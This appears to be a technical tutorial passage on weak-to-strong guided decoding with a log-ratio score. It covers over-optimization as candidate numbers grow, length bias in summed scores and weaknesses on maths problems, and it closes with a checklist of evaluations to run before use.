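A good test of any prefix score is whether quality improves as the search gets more candidates. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) compares scorers on maths problems, using 4, 8, 20 and 100 candidates per stage. However many responses the search keeps, it divides the same total among them, so a wider beam doesn't get extra compute. If quality stays flat over a range like that, the search is wasting compute on candidates that the score can't distinguish.

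### Selecting too hard

More candidates can also make answers worse, because they give the search more chances to find text that the score overrates. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are good and worth 1, and 69% are mediocre and worth 0.5. The remaining 1% are worthless but contain a phrase that the score loves, so they rank above everything else. The score ranks the other answers correctly. Best-of-N then gives these averages:

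| N | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.53 |

This is over-optimization, in which the score of the chosen answer keeps rising with N while its quality peaks and then falls. The search repeats the selection at every chunk, so overrated phrases can accumulate. If one chunk in a hundred contains such a phrase and a search with W = 1 chooses from sixteen chunks each round, a ten-chunk answer will contain about 1.5 of them on average, compared with 0.1 in an unguided answer.

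Chegini and Feizi found a clear case of this with a different score. They sampled solutions to MATH problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B and chose the one to which Qwen2.5-32B gave the highest average log-probability per token. As the number of samples rose from 8 to 32, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the samples rose from 71.0% to 83.8%, but the accuracy of the chosen solution fell from 55.8% to 52.6%. The accuracy of the most common answer rose from 56.6% to 63.0% over the same range.

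The log-ratio behaved similarly on summaries when Zhou and colleagues raised K while keeping W at 1. The limit on drift from the large model doesn't prevent this.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) also reports that beam search doesn't always improve with more beams, and compares this to over-optimization. One of its repairs is a threshold on the entropy of the next-token distribution. When the next words are obvious, a difference between two models' scores can wrongly override them, and the threshold guards against this. With the threshold, larger beams helped in some cases, and the search took less computation. A chunk-level search could likewise score candidates only where the large model is uncertain, but this would need its own test.

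The simplest repair is to use fewer candidates, and one batch of samples is enough to choose the number. A user can sample sixteen responses to each prompt, grade them all once, and find the response with the highest log-ratio among the first 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the grade of the selected response peaks at 4, a larger N hurts best-of-N. The search selects more often, so it needs the same check at several values of K.

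### Scores that depend on length

The log-ratio score is a sum over tokens, so length can affect it even when quality doesn't change. Suppose a pair of small models gives ordinary text from the large model an average log-ratio of +0.05 per token. A 100-token answer then scores 5 and a 200-token answer scores 10. If the average is −0.05, the scores are −5 and −10, so the shorter answer scores higher.

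Within a round, this has little effect on unfinished candidates because they all have the same number of the large model's tokens. It matters when a finished response competes with longer ones and in the final choice. It applies in full to best-of-N, which compares complete responses that can differ greatly in length.

The obvious correction, dividing the score by the number of tokens, breaks the link between the score and the reward. Suppose a perfectly tuned pair gives a 100-token answer a score of 2 and a 200-token answer a score of 3. The longer answer has the higher reward, but it averages 0.015 per token and the shorter one averages 0.020, so dividing by length would choose the shorter answer.

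Averaging may not remove the bias either. Chegini and Feizi split Qwen2.5-1.5B's solutions into reasoning steps and had Qwen2.5-32B score each step given the ones before it. On all three sets of maths problems, longer steps got a higher average probability per token, probably because the end of a long step is easy to predict from its beginning. They avoided the bias by comparing chunks of equal length, as weak-to-strong search already does. Their score is a single model's log-probability. Weak-to-strong search also subtracts an untuned model's log-probability, which may cancel part of the effect, but they didn't test a tuned and untuned pair.

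Total log-probabilities also vary with output length. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports much lower totals for beam search than for several other methods, especially with Qwen models, and attributes this to beam search's longer outputs.

Chunks of equal length can end in the middle of a sentence. The search in *From Correctness to Utility* instead pauses at sentence, line or paragraph breaks, with a limit of 256 tokens per stage. This gives the scorer more natural text, but a search that used a summed score would then have to compare chunks of different lengths in every round.

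The sixteen unguided responses per prompt from the previous test can also reveal a length bias. If the responses with the highest log-ratio are consistently longer than the average response to the same prompt, and a length-controlled judge doesn't prefer them, the score is rewarding length. One could correct this by subtracting a fixed amount per token, chosen so that score and length are uncorrelated across answers to the same prompt. In the example with +0.05 per token, subtracting 0.05 per token would bring both answers to zero. Capping the length is a cruder correction, but it prevents the worst cases.

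### Problems with right answers

On a maths problem, the large model may write a correct step that is too advanced for either small model. Both then give it a low probability, and the difference between their log-probabilities is weak evidence of whether the step is right. Suppose a clever substitution has log-probabilities of −40.0 under the tuned model and −39.5 under the untuned one, so it scores −0.5. A familiar but mistaken step has −12.0 and −12.8, so it scores +0.8 and the search keeps it instead of the substitution.

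Zhou, Liu, Ding and their colleagues tested reviews, summaries and general instructions, so their results don't show how often this happens. The ranking tests described earlier are some cause for concern, because a log-ratio that was almost perfect on one maths dataset did little better than guessing on another.

Chegini and Feizi (June 2026) reversed the roles. A small model writes *k* chunks of 20 tokens, a large model scores them, and the small model continues from the best one. Their more successful score is the large model's average log-probability per token minus the small model's. It has the same form as the log-ratio, but it measures how the two models differ in ability, not what preference tuning changed. With Qwen2.5-1.5B writing, Qwen2.5-32B scoring and *k* = 32, the accuracies in percent were:

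| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 55.6 | 52.8 | 19.1 |
| Most common answer among 32 | 79.7 | 63.0 | 26.1 |
| Best-of-32, large model's log-probability | 80.7 | 52.6 | 21.3 |
| Chunk-level selection | 92.5 | 68.8 | 39.0 |
| Large model alone | 94.8 | 78.0 | 50.0 |

Chunk-level selection came close to the large model on the grade-school problems of GSM8K but was well behind it on the other two sets. It did about as well as or better than a search guided by a 72-billion-parameter model trained to score reasoning steps, which scored 92.3, 69.8 and 32.4 on the three sets.

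Selecting chunks during generation can solve problems that independent sampling misses. When Llama 3.2 1B generated eight candidate chunks at a time and Llama 3.1 70B scored them, this method solved 71.3% of GSM8K. Eight independent samples included a correct solution for only 70.5% of the problems, so a perfect scorer choosing among those samples would have done slightly worse.

These results support selecting among short chunks on maths, but only when the scoring model is much better at maths than the generating model. They don't show that a weak scoring model would help a strong generating model. Chegini and Feizi tested only maths, with both models from the same family, and left coding as an open question.

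Their method has no obvious efficiency advantage for someone who can run the large model. To keep 20 tokens at *k* = 32, the large model has to process 640, which takes 32 times as many operations as writing the 20 tokens itself, although it can process all 640 in parallel.

When an answer can be checked, a direct check is a better first choice than a preference score. In the table above, taking the most common answer improved the small model's accuracy on all three sets without any scorer. For code, running the tests can similarly replace the scorer. A user who still wants weak-to-strong search for such a task can evaluate it by counting how often it discards partial solutions that the large model would have finished correctly. It helps to count hard problems separately, because the small models are least likely to follow the reasoning there.

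### Checks before use

These checks start with the one that needs the fewest resources. All of them use typical prompts that weren't used to choose the settings, and grades that don't come from the log-ratio.

1. Confirm that the untuned small model is the exact starting point of the tuned one, and that the code subtracts log-probabilities instead of dividing them.
2. Sample sixteen unguided responses to each prompt and grade them. If none of them is good, selection has little to work with.
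3. See which response the log-ratio picks from the first 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the grades fall as the number grows, use fewer candidates or another pair.
4. Compare the lengths of the chosen responses with the average for the same prompt.
5. Have the large model finish both kept and dropped openings. If the kept ones don't lead to better answers, use longer chunks, a larger W or a trained value function.
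6. Compare the search with unguided sampling, with best-of-N at N = W × K, and with the tuned small model on its own. If a good reward model is available, include best-of-N with that reward too.
7. For maths or code, add the most common answer or the test results as a baseline, and report hard problems separately.
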